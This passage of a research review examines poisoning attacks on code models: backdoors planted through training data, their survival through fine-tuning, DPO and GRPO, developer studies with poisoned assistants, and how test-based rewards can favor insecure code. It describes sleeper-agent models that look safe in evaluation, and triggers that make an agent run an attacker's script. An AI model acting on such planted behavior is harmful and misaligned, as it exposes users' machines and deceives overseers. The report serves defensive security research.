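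Group size may be another reason. The collection had 73 insecure snippets in the data-protection group. If the 33 test descriptions came from these, 40 were left, which is the largest number that the team poisoned. At that setting, the model would have seen hardly any secure answers to data-protection requests, and the same is true of insecure configurations. The group for unchecked input had 109 snippets, so 75 would have been left, and at most about half of them were poisoned. For the first two groups, then, poisoning 5.8% of the whole training set may have meant poisoning nearly all of the examples that mattered. This fits the counting argument from the completion models.

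### Whether the poisoned code was correct

Cotroneo and colleagues defined a successful attack more strictly than the completion studies did, requiring the model's code to be both correct and vulnerable. But they measured correctness and vulnerability separately, and they measured correctness without running any code.

They measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's code into a reference solution, scaled so that identical texts score 100% and very different ones score close to zero. CodeBERT averaged 45.96% before the attack and 46.55% after it, and CodeT5+ went from 48.23% to 47.62%. Neither change was statistically significant, but Seq2Seq's rise from 26.83% to 29.70% was. The team thinks it improved because insecure snippets are shorter and a weak model can reproduce them more easily.

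The team chose edit distance because earlier work had found it to be among the measures that best track the correctness of security-related Python code. It is still a poor substitute for a functional test. An answer missing one closing bracket scores almost 100% but doesn't run, and a correct answer that uses a different approach can score very low. Scores below 50% also show that even the clean models' answers were usually far from the reference, but not how many of them worked. The small changes in score do show that the poison left the general quality of the pretrained models about the same.

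The swaps also differ in how likely they are to pass a functional test. One example reduces an encryption key from 2,048 to 1,024 bits, which would pass almost any ordinary test. Another replaces an encrypted connection to a mail server with a plain one, which fails if the server accepts only encrypted connections. The snippets in the dataset were also short, averaging 31 tokens for the secure ones and 24 for the insecure ones, or a line or two of Python. The study moved from completing code to writing it on request, but it leaves open whether a poisoned model can put a flaw into a complete program that passes its tests.

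Improta (2024), in *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*, proposed taking the same attack further. Researchers already train models to repair code, using pairs of faulty and corrected programs. Improta suggests training such a model in the opposite direction, to replace clean snippets with functionally equivalent vulnerable ones. In the example, a C program reads a line of text with fgets, which stops at a given length. The insecure version uses gets, which has no limit, so a long enough line overwrites other parts of the program's memory. Both versions would usually pass a test with short lines. They aren't exactly equivalent, because fgets keeps the newline character and gets drops it, so a strict test could detect the difference.

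This position paper reports no results, so it shows only that someone who works on these attacks finds the idea plausible. Its planned evaluation would again measure correctness by similarity to a reference. The plan does include an important case that the Naples team hadn't tried, in which the poison enters during pretraining and the developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data.

### How much poison a larger model needs

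Researchers usually report poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, it becomes harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks do need a fixed percentage by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Following a common rule, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

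The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and repeated every setting three times, which made 72 models in all. They measured the attack by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

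The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size and had raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text. The result got so much attention because an attacker who needed 0.1% of that text, the share that earlier work on pretraining had assumed, would have to place about 155,000 documents of the same length.

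The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The payloads made the models write gibberish, switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests, and none involved vulnerable code. Souly and colleagues call these a narrow subset of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behavior needs more data. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, limited the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, a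 news article on the study, says earlier work suggests that attacks such as planting insecure code are much harder.

There is also a more specific reason for doubt, which is that by the same counting argument, poison competes only with clean examples of the same choice. A strange trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so poison that uses it has almost no competition however much text the developer adds. But if the trigger is a request to encrypt a file, clean data contains many secure answers to it, and a corpus 20 times as large has about 20 times as many. The attacker would then need about 20 times as much poison to keep the same share.

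The fine-tuning experiment doesn't settle this, because nearly all the clean data the team added consisted of harmless requests. They kept the number of refusals, the examples closest to the attack, equal to the number of poisoned examples throughout. The dilution trials of Aghakhani and colleagues had the same limitation. So the near-constant number of poisoned examples probably carries over to insecure code with a rare trigger, such as a phrase that marks one company's files, but it would be unsafe to assume this for an attack on everyone who asks for a common task.

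### What later training leaves in place

The best-known early work on whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained models to have hidden behaviors, such as inserting flaws into code when the prompt stated a particular year, and then gave the models standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in evaluation but still had the backdoor.

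That work is close to this report's subject because one of the payloads was insecure code. But the researchers controlled the fine-tuning that planted it, whereas an outsider who can only publish files does not. The later training aimed to make the models safe in general, and its rewards came from judgments about answers, not from tests.

Souly and colleagues found a case where later training did weaken a backdoor. They took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters (Pythia, unrelated to Microsoft's system of the same name) and poisoned it until it nearly always switched to German after the trigger. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They had only three comparisons and drew no general rule. They didn't test whether their backdoors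 survive fine-tuning and safety training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed one planted behavior through every stage of training, including RLVR. They built agents that work in a command line, where the model writes commands and the computer runs them. The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, which lets the attacker run code of their choice on the user's machine. This is an action the agent takes, and the study didn't test whether the model writes vulnerable code.

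They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. All later training used clean data. The fine-tuning data held about 130,000 examples, half of them on terminal commands, and another 15,000 or so with safe answers to risky requests. They then used 9,369 pairs of answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the answer people preferred in each pair. The last stage was GRPO on 200 command-line tasks, with a verifier scoring 16 answers to each task.

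The team tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would turn up naturally on that company's computers. The team also compared two kinds of poisoned documents, demonstrations of an agent reacting to the trigger and ordinary prose that stated the rule. Prose worked far better. With the file-path trigger, the largest model ended at 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with demonstrations.

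The table gives the results for prose. Each figure is the share of about 1,000 test prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the payload, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and model size | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
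| Rare characters, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare characters, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare characters, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The figures after pretraining were low because the model didn't yet know the chat format in which the agent receives and answers requests, even though it had learned the rule. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor appeared. DPO then changed almost nothing. GRPO lowered the rate in five of the six rows, but the drops were small compared with the differences between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the final rate was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another.

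A rate over 32 answers favors the attacker, although the team points out that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the payload in 48.7% of single answers after fine-tuning, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after GRPO. With the rare-character trigger, the rates were 2.2%, 2.3% and 1.8%. By this measure, the behavior survived later training equally well with both triggers, but it was common only with the file-path trigger.

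The poisoned models almost never produced the payload without the trigger, and models that the team trained without poison never produced it. Poisoned and unpoisoned models scored about the same on ordinary tasks.

All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% in the file-path rows can't come from differences in the data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' view that larger models learn more from the same poison. But the corpus contained far more poison than theirs, about 500,000 documents at the 0.1% rate. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the largest model with the rare-character trigger ran the payload on 1.4% of prompts after GRPO, compared with 20.0% in the matching run at the full amount. They did a single run at each lower setting, so these numbers are rough. Still, the effect was slight even with ten times the 250 documents that were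 enough to produce gibberish.

The GRPO result is the most relevant one for code models, but it has two limitations. First, the stage made only ten passes over 200 tasks. Companies may train for much longer, and the small declines after GRPO could add up. Second, the tasks were ordinary command-line exercises that presumably never contained the trigger. Reinforcement learning can discourage only what the model writes during training, so this stage probably never penalized the payload. If the trigger had appeared, the download command would probably have failed the task and earned no reward, whereas an insecure program that passes its tests would still have earned it.

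*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) also reports high success rates for planting a harmful action in coding agents. The action stayed about as frequent through a later GRPO stage, which the attacker also runs in their scenario. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) reports average success of up to 99.34% against code models that reason before they answer, but its attack acts while the model is in use and doesn't touch the training data.

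The payload Hu and colleagues used was a fixed string, which a model can memorize. A coding agent that inserts a vulnerability suited to each project would have to adapt the flaw to code it had never seen. Hu and colleagues did not test this, and they consider it an open question whether poisoning can plant such behavior as durably.

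## Studies of developers who receive poisoned suggestions

The attack success rates given so far measure what a model writes. A planted flaw reaches a real program only if a programmer keeps it, and someone who knows what ECB is can remove it in seconds. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied whether professional developers remove such flaws when nobody has warned them that their assistant is poisoned.

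They started with an online survey, which got 238 usable responses. Nearly nine in ten respondents were students, although most had also worked as paid programmers, and 95% had used AI coding tools. The survey distinguished completion tools, which continue the code a developer is typing, from generation tools, which write code from a description in English. About half of the respondents (50.8%) trusted completion tools "often" or "always", but only 12.2% trusted generation tools that much. People who distrusted the tools mostly complained about bugs and code that didn't do what they wanted, and only three mentioned security. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 91.9% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks. In a short quiz, 18.5% found the flaw in a piece of AES code, although 81.5% said they had some experience with security.

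### Three tasks with a poisoned assistant

For the laboratory study, the team recruited 30 developers from three software companies, who had an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a poisoned completion tool, ten used a poisoned generation tool and ten had no AI tool. Each group included four people who worked in security. Both tools ran inside a popular code editor and used a 6.1-billion-parameter version of CodeGen that the team had poisoned with the TROJANPUZZLE method. The participants didn't know about the poisoning or that the study was about security.

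The developers had to write three short Python programs. The first encrypted social security numbers with AES. The poisoned model suggested ECB mode and a fixed key written into the source code, so anyone who can read the code can decrypt the records. The second program looked up students in a database by their major, and the model suggested pasting the user's text directly into the query, which allows SQL injection. The third found the internet address of a domain by running a system command. The suggested code passed the whole command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so an attacker could add a second command after the domain name.

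The table shows how many developers in each group had each flaw in their finished code. "Planted" means the flaw came from the poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | No tool | Completion tool | Of these, planted | Generation tool | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 4 | 10 of 10 | 9 |
| ECB mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 3 | 8 of 10 | 8 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 | 9 of 10 | 9 |
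| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 7 of 10 | 7 |

One developer without a tool failed the encryption task, so that group has nine results for the first two flaws. Every other program passed the team's functional tests. The earlier poisoning experiments had not run the code containing their payloads, so this is the first evidence in this report that planted flaws can end up in working programs. However, the developers contributed to this result, since they could edit the suggestions before submitting.

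The 70% for command injection may be slightly too low. The team counted three developers in the generation group as safe, but one of them had kept the call to the shell and rejected domain names containing either of two special characters. A shell accepts several other ways of starting a second command, so a stricter reviewer could have counted eight flawed programs instead of seven.

### Which flaws came from the poison

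The team recorded the developers' screens and read all the finished code by hand. They labeled a vulnerability "poisoned" if the developer had accepted the tool's insecure suggestion, and "flawed" otherwise. In the completion group, eight programs were open to SQL injection, and the team attributed five of these vulnerabilities to the developers because the code differed from the suggestion.

These labels show where the insecure code came from, but not whether the developer would have written a safe program without the tool. The group without a tool is a better guide. Nine of its ten members wrote a query open to SQL injection, and the tenth said they wrote a safe one by accident while fixing errors. So although all nine vulnerable queries in the generation group came from the poison, the poison may not have increased the number of vulnerable programs. For ECB mode, by contrast, the generation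 group had eight flawed programs and the group without a tool had one.

The developers without a tool did better on the other tasks largely because they relied on material they found online, which was safer than the poisoned assistant's suggestions. Several copied the same web example, which used a random key and a secure mode, and two others chose a secure mode that the library's documentation recommended. In the third task, eight wrote safe code without thinking about the shell, because Python doesn't use it unless the programmer asks for it.

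The p-value that Oh and colleagues report for the difference between the three groups (p < 0.0005) overstates the evidence. Their test statistic equals the one obtained by pooling all 118 results as if they came from 118 people, although each developer supplied up to four. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, can compare the generation group with the group without a tool on one flaw at a time. If the tool made no difference, a gap as large as the one for ECB would occur about 0.6% of the time, so that result is fairly solid. For command injection, the figure is about 7%, so that result is only suggestive.

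### Why the generation tool did more harm

Most developers in the completion group began by searching the web. Many pasted in a complete example, which left nothing for the tool to complete. Others typed out code they had just read and ignored the suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write. Developers mainly accepted suggestions when something went wrong. One security specialist had chosen a secure mode, ran into an unrelated error and accepted ECB while trying to fix it. He also accepted the fixed key after an error about the key's length, and told the interviewer, "I just used the code that the tool suggested."

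Developers in the generation group usually started by giving the tool a short request such as "Generate AES encryption". They skimmed the code it returned, ran it and submitted it if the output was what they expected. Running the code doesn't reveal these flaws, because the insecure code still produces the expected output.

The laboratory result is the reverse of the survey's, where people said they trusted completion tools more. The two don't directly contradict each other, because the survey respondents were mostly students and the laboratory participants were professionals. But they suggest that how much people say they trust a tool is a poor guide to how much of its code they will keep.

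Expertise didn't help much either. None of the eight security specialists who had a tool used a secure key. In the completion group, all six non-specialists chose a secure mode, but only one of the four specialists did. The specialists generally knew about these problems but said they had focused on getting the programs to work in the limited time. These subgroups are too small to show that specialists do worse, but the results give no reason to rely on expertise as a defense.

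### A comparison with a clean model

Oh and colleagues had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so they couldn't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an assistant. Yan and colleagues included a clean model in a small study of their CodeBreaker attack. Ten programmers, six with security experience, first used the poisoned model to build a web page that displays product categories from another site. The model suggested code with two planted flaws: a template that doesn't neutralize HTML and a web request with the certificate check turned off. The participants then used a clean model to write a simple chat server.

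Nine of the ten accepted at least one planted flaw, mostly by copying and pasting. The tenth disliked the quality of AI-written code and edited the suggestions slightly, but left a planted flaw in place. In the comparison of the two models, eight participants accepted the poisoned code and seven accepted the clean code, which is not a significant difference.

That result is consistent with programmers treating poisoned and clean suggestions alike, but it doesn't prove that they do. Ten people are too few to show that two rates are equal. The poisoned and clean models were also used for different tasks, always in the same order, so it is unknown how the same people would have done on the first task with a clean model.

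### Ordinary assistants and insecure code

Some of the harm may come from using any assistant. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people access to OpenAI's Codex, an early code model that nobody had deliberately poisoned, and had 14 others work without it. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates. These are the secure-and-correct rates for four of the five tasks:

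| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Opening files only inside one folder | 6% | 21% |
| Adding a row to a database | 24% | 43% |

Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed. The statistical support is weaker than it looks in the table, since one person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points. In simple comparisons, the team found significant differences on particular mistakes, such as SQL injection (36% with the assistant, 7% without). But when they controlled for experience and background, the assistant's effect was not significant on any single task at their corrected threshold, and the combined effect was borderline (p = 0.056).

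The participants with the assistant were also more confident on average, on every task, that their answers were secure. One of them received a working but insecure program for signing messages, wrote tests for it and submitted it once it passed. Oh and colleagues saw the same habit in their generation group, although nobody had attacked the model in this study.

Other studies have found little or no harm. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers do one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection and to let a program read a Gmail account with the user's permission. Copilot had no significant effect on security, partly because no program in either condition was fully secure. For example, none of the encrypted-connection programs checked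 that the server's name matched its certificate. If every developer makes a mistake without an assistant, a study can't show that the assistant makes it more common. But Copilot doubled the number of working programs on the harder task, from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22.

The developers in this study knew that security would count, but only two clearly raised it on their own when prompting Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues also summarize two earlier trials. In one, by Sandoval and others, 58 students wrote C code, and those with Codex made at most 10% more critical security errors than those without it. In the other, by Asare and others, 25 people used Copilot, which improved security only on the more complex problem.

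These results suggest that an insecure assistant does the most damage where programmers would otherwise have found a safe example or relied on a safe default. ECB mode and the shell call fit this description, but SQL injection in the study by Oh and colleagues doesn't. Aghakhani and colleagues suspected that flaws already common in public code are easier to plant, but programmers would have introduced many of those flaws anyway, so attackers may gain less by planting them.

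### How people review code written by agents

The programs in these experiments were a few lines long, and the participants at least glanced at them. A coding agent can change many files at once and submit the result as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it becomes part of the project. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use such agents. Of these, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code, and 38% said they rely on automated tests or similar checks. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 38% may include people who also review the code themselves. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with what agents produce. These answers are self-reported, and the team did not design the sample to be representative.

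A planted behavior may also be absent from the code that developers review. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the payload was a command that the agent ran, which need not leave any trace in the finished program. Of the careful code reviewers in Wu and colleagues' study, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely.

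GitHub records show what reviewers did, but not how carefully they read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and 16% had a recorded human reviewer. Human-written code gets little recorded review too. In projects that received both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the human ones. The type of participation differed, since about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool. The person running the agent may also have checked the code before submitting it, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read it.

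Some evidence suggests that people review AI-written code more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Review also varies between products. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from Copilot received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those from OpenAI's Codex agent and a rival, Devin, typically got one or two quick ones.

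More review doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a vulnerability. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) studied changes that agents made for security purposes. Many contained familiar weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal. Maintainers still merged many of them, while rejecting others over minor issues. None of these studies planted a known flaw and counted how many reviewers caught it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that existing work reveals little about how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes.

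### From the laboratory to current practice

The chance that a request ends in a planted flaw is the chance that the model writes the flaw times the chance that the developer keeps it. The laboratory studies measured the second factor, using tools built to suggest the flaw on exactly the tasks the participants received. In a real attack, the model would usually suggest it on fewer requests. The participants also had little at stake, since their programs weren't going to be used and nobody else would review them. A company may run a static analyzer or have a colleague check the code, and either could catch a fixed key or ECB mode. So the share of developers in the generation group who kept the planted code, 70% to 90%, is not an estimate of how often such an attack would succeed in a company.

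Developers who now delegate more of the work may read less of the code than the participants did. Anyone who checks only the test results will keep every planted flaw that the tests miss, however much they know about security. None of these studies measured how often people rely on test results alone, but the generation group came close to doing so, even though its programs were short enough to read in a minute.

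## How a test-based reward differs from a training example

Most of the attacks described so far put insecure code into text that the model learned to reproduce. In RLVR, the model writes the answers itself, so an outsider can influence only the tasks and the tests. The arithmetic of GRPO, the RLVR method introduced earlier, shows when a test pushes a model toward insecure code and when it has no effect.

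### The model's own answers, weighted by reward

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes GRPO and fine-tuning in one framework. Both methods adjust the model's weights to change the probability of some text, and both multiply the adjustment by a coefficient. In fine-tuning, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the text comes from the current model and the coefficient is the advantage. When the advantage is negative, training makes the text less probable.

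GRPO collects G answers to one task and scores each of them. If answer i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation, √((1/G) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)²).

In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so training doesn't single out the line that made a program pass. The line that selects an encryption mode is weighted the same as the comments and variable names.

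If the reward is 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise, an answer's advantage depends only on whether it passes and on the share p of its group that passes. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) derive an advantage of +√((1 − p)/p) for a passing answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failing one in *When Right Meets Wrong*. A passing answer gains more when fewer others pass. In a group of eight, a lone passing answer gets about +2.65, while each of seven passing answers gets about +0.38.

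### Eight answers to one task

Suppose the model writes eight programs for a task, some secure and some insecure, and the verifier runs only functional tests. The table shows three situations.

| Situation | Insecure programs that pass | Secure programs that pass | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing | Average, insecure | Average, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pass rates | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |
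| Insecure programs pass more often | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Only insecure programs pass | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

If the four insecure and four secure programs have equal pass rates, and six of the eight pass, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43. A passing program then gets a normalized reward of 0.25/0.43 ≈ +0.58, and a failing one gets −0.75/0.43 ≈ −1.73. Training strengthens three of the insecure programs by 0.58 each and weakens the fourth by 1.73, so the changes cancel out. The same happens to the secure programs.

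If one more secure program fails, the mean reward falls to 0.625. The average advantage is then (3 × 0.77 − 1.29)/4 ≈ +0.26 for the insecure programs and −0.26 for the secure ones. When only the two insecure programs pass, both get the large positive advantage and the six secure programs get a negative one.

These figures use a standard deviation with the group size G as the divisor. Some software divides by G − 1 instead, which makes every advantage about 6% smaller but doesn't change any sign.

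If u is the pass rate of the insecure programs in a group and s that of the secure ones, their average advantages differ by

(u − s) / σ.

This expression has no term for security, so a functional test favors insecure code exactly when the model's insecure programs pass it more often than its secure programs do.

### A test that is indifferent to security

A test with no bearing on security neither teaches nor removes an insecure habit on average, as the first row of the table indicates, but a single update usually isn't neutral. If every program has the same 75% chance of passing, a group of four secure and four insecure programs ends in an exact tie only about a third of the time. In the other groups, one kind passes more often by chance, and the update pushes the model toward it. Each kind is equally likely to benefit, so the expected push is zero.

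Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reach a similar condition by a different method. They analyze the ideal end point of RLVR with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and assume each answer follows one of a fixed set of patterns. They prove that if a pattern's chance of success is statistically independent of its safety, the model's average safety doesn't change. If the two are related, their covariance limits how far safety can move.

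They also tested models on five sets of harmful requests, with a classifier scoring each reply from 0 (safe) to 4. RLVR lowered the score by 0.02 on average, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.83. But safety here meant not giving harmful replies, and the models had trained on mathematics or, in one case, code. Success at a math problem has little to do with whether a model writes hate speech, so the two can easily be independent. For code, passing the tests and being secure are properties of the same program, so there is much less reason to expect them to be independent.

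GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how much it rewards changing a token's probability before it collects new answers. With a typical limit of 20%, GRPO gives no further reward for raising a token's probability in a good answer above 1.2 times its old value, or for lowering it in a bad answer below 0.8 times. Clipping has no effect when training makes only one update per batch of answers, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the probabilities have not moved yet. But GRPO also allows several updates per batch.

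*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised one model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in proportion to its current value. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 5% can rise only to 6%, which favors whatever the model already tends to do. If this explanation is right, even a reward unrelated to security could strengthen an insecure habit.

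Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. They found gains from random rewards in other model families too, but they calculate that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal of its own. In their analysis, it makes the model's output less varied. They also cite a team that found no consistent gains from random rewards and sometimes losses. None of this work measured the security of code, and a functional test isn't random, since it rewards working programs. But if training makes a model less varied, a model that usually writes ECB might come to write it almost always, and one that usually writes CBC might stop writing ECB. The zero in the table therefore applies to one update and doesn't determine the effect of thousands.

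### Groups that give no signal

If all eight programs pass, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software must avoid dividing by zero. *MedLoc-R1* (2026), for example, adds a small constant under the root. Every advantage is then zero, and *RePO* (2025) notes that this weakens training on tasks that are too easy or too hard. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a version that trains only on answers with a nonzero advantage, which excludes any group in which every answer passes.

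For 0/1 rewards, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the size of the update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of answers that pass. This value is 0.5 when half the answers pass, about 0.22 when 95% pass and zero when all do. Training on an easy task therefore won't change a model that always solves it with working but insecure code.

A test-based reward also can't reinforce an insecure pattern that the model never writes. Even a test that only insecure code can pass won't push the model toward insecure code if all eight programs in a group are secure, because they all fail and every advantage is zero. If the model writes the pattern 1% of the time, a group of eight contains it about 8% of the time, and a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, contains it about 47% of the time.

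A test-based reward differs most from a poisoned training example in how strongly it pushes the model toward insecure code. In a single choice between a secure and an insecure ending, the model picks the insecure one with probability q, which it computes from a raw score for each ending. One fine-tuning example with the insecure ending raises that ending's score in proportion to 1 − q. In GRPO, if the insecure answers pass and the secure ones fail, the score instead rises in proportion to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, averaged over the groups that the model might produce.

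| Chance that the model writes the payload | Push from one poisoned example | Average push from one group of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.46 |

When the model already writes the payload half the time, a poisoned example and a test-based reward push about equally hard. At 1%, the poisoned example pushes about 38 times harder, because most groups contain no insecure answer and so give no push. These numbers ignore differences in learning rate and the many choices in a real program. Still, they show that fine-tuning results can't simply be carried over to test-based rewards. A few hundred examples can teach a model something it hardly ever wrote, but the effect of a reward depends on what the model already writes.

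### What the rewarded program has to do

Code in a poisoned training file doesn't have to work, but under RLVR a program must run and pass its tests to earn the reward. This requirement applies only to the program as a whole, and all its tokens share one advantage. In a given group, an insecure function that no test calls can therefore be reinforced as strongly as the code that made the program pass, even if the function doesn't work. It gets no systematic benefit, though, because it is penalized along with the rest of the code whenever the program fails.

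Insecure code also strictly has to pass the tests only if the reward is all or nothing. If a developer instead rewards the fraction of tests passed, insecure code has to do better than the rest of its group, which can be much easier. For example, a program that passes two tests out of ten would get a positive advantage if the other seven programs in its group passed none.

### How a preference for insecure code could still get in

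The clearest way to poison a test-based reward is to include a test that only insecure code can pass, such as Roesner and Kohno's certificate test. Someone could also write such a test by accident. For example, a tester who wants to cover more of the YAML format might test a settings loader with a file that contains an unusual Python object. A program that calls yaml.load would pass, while one that calls yaml.safe_load would fail.

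Adding a security term to the reward may not solve this problem. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), functional tests count for 0.6 of the reward and a static analyzer for 0.4. Suppose the tests are all or nothing and the analyzer gives secure programs full marks and insecure programs none. If only the two insecure programs pass the tests, they earn 0.6 each and the six secure ones earn 0.4 each. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the gap doesn't matter and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, as before.

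The term does help in the other two situations. With equal pass rates, the secure programs average +0.61 and the insecure ones −0.61. When the insecure programs pass 3 of 4 tests and the secure ones 2 of 4, the averages are +0.41 for secure and −0.41 for insecure. With these weights, secure code has the higher average as long as the pass rates differ by less than two thirds and the analyzer recognizes the flaw. In the pilot evaluation in *SecureCodeRL*, the analyzer found nothing in any program, so the term was the same for all of them, and a constant cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

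A preference for insecure code could also arise without a malicious test, if a task is easier to pass insecurely. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) observes that most security fixes add code, such as an extra condition. Each addition is another chance to make a mistake. For example, a file server that refuses every name containing two consecutive dots is safe from the simplest path traversal, but it would fail a test that requests a harmless file called report..final.pdf. An insecure server with no check would pass.

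Whether the secure and insecure versions pass equally often depends on how often the model gets the secure version right. A correct check doesn't make code fail a fair test, so a model that always writes correct checks would have equal pass rates. A model that often gets the checks wrong would have unequal pass rates, even on the same tests. The equal pass rates in the first row of the table are therefore an assumption that a developer has to test for each model and each kind of task.

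Prompts and starter code are a third way to poison training, and may be the easiest for an outsider to use. A prompt that suggests an insecure pattern makes the model write it more often. That alone creates no preference for the pattern, because GRPO trains on what the model writes and not on the prompt, and a test that doesn't distinguish secure from insecure code gives both an expected advantage of zero. The suggestion matters when something else favors insecure code. If it raises the chance of the pattern from 1% to 50% and only insecure code passes, the push in the table above goes from 0.026 to 0.46.

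A prompt can also change which answers pass without any change to the verifier. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) noticed that a model trained to refuse harmful requests still complies occasionally if someone samples enough answers. They combined such requests with ordinary verifiable problems in prompts designed so that a model that refused would not reach the answer the verifier checked. The verifier worked correctly, but refusing earned no reward. Their aim was to get harmful replies, so applying the method to insecure code is an extrapolation. The model also learns the behavior in the context of those prompts, and experiments would have to test whether it appears without them.

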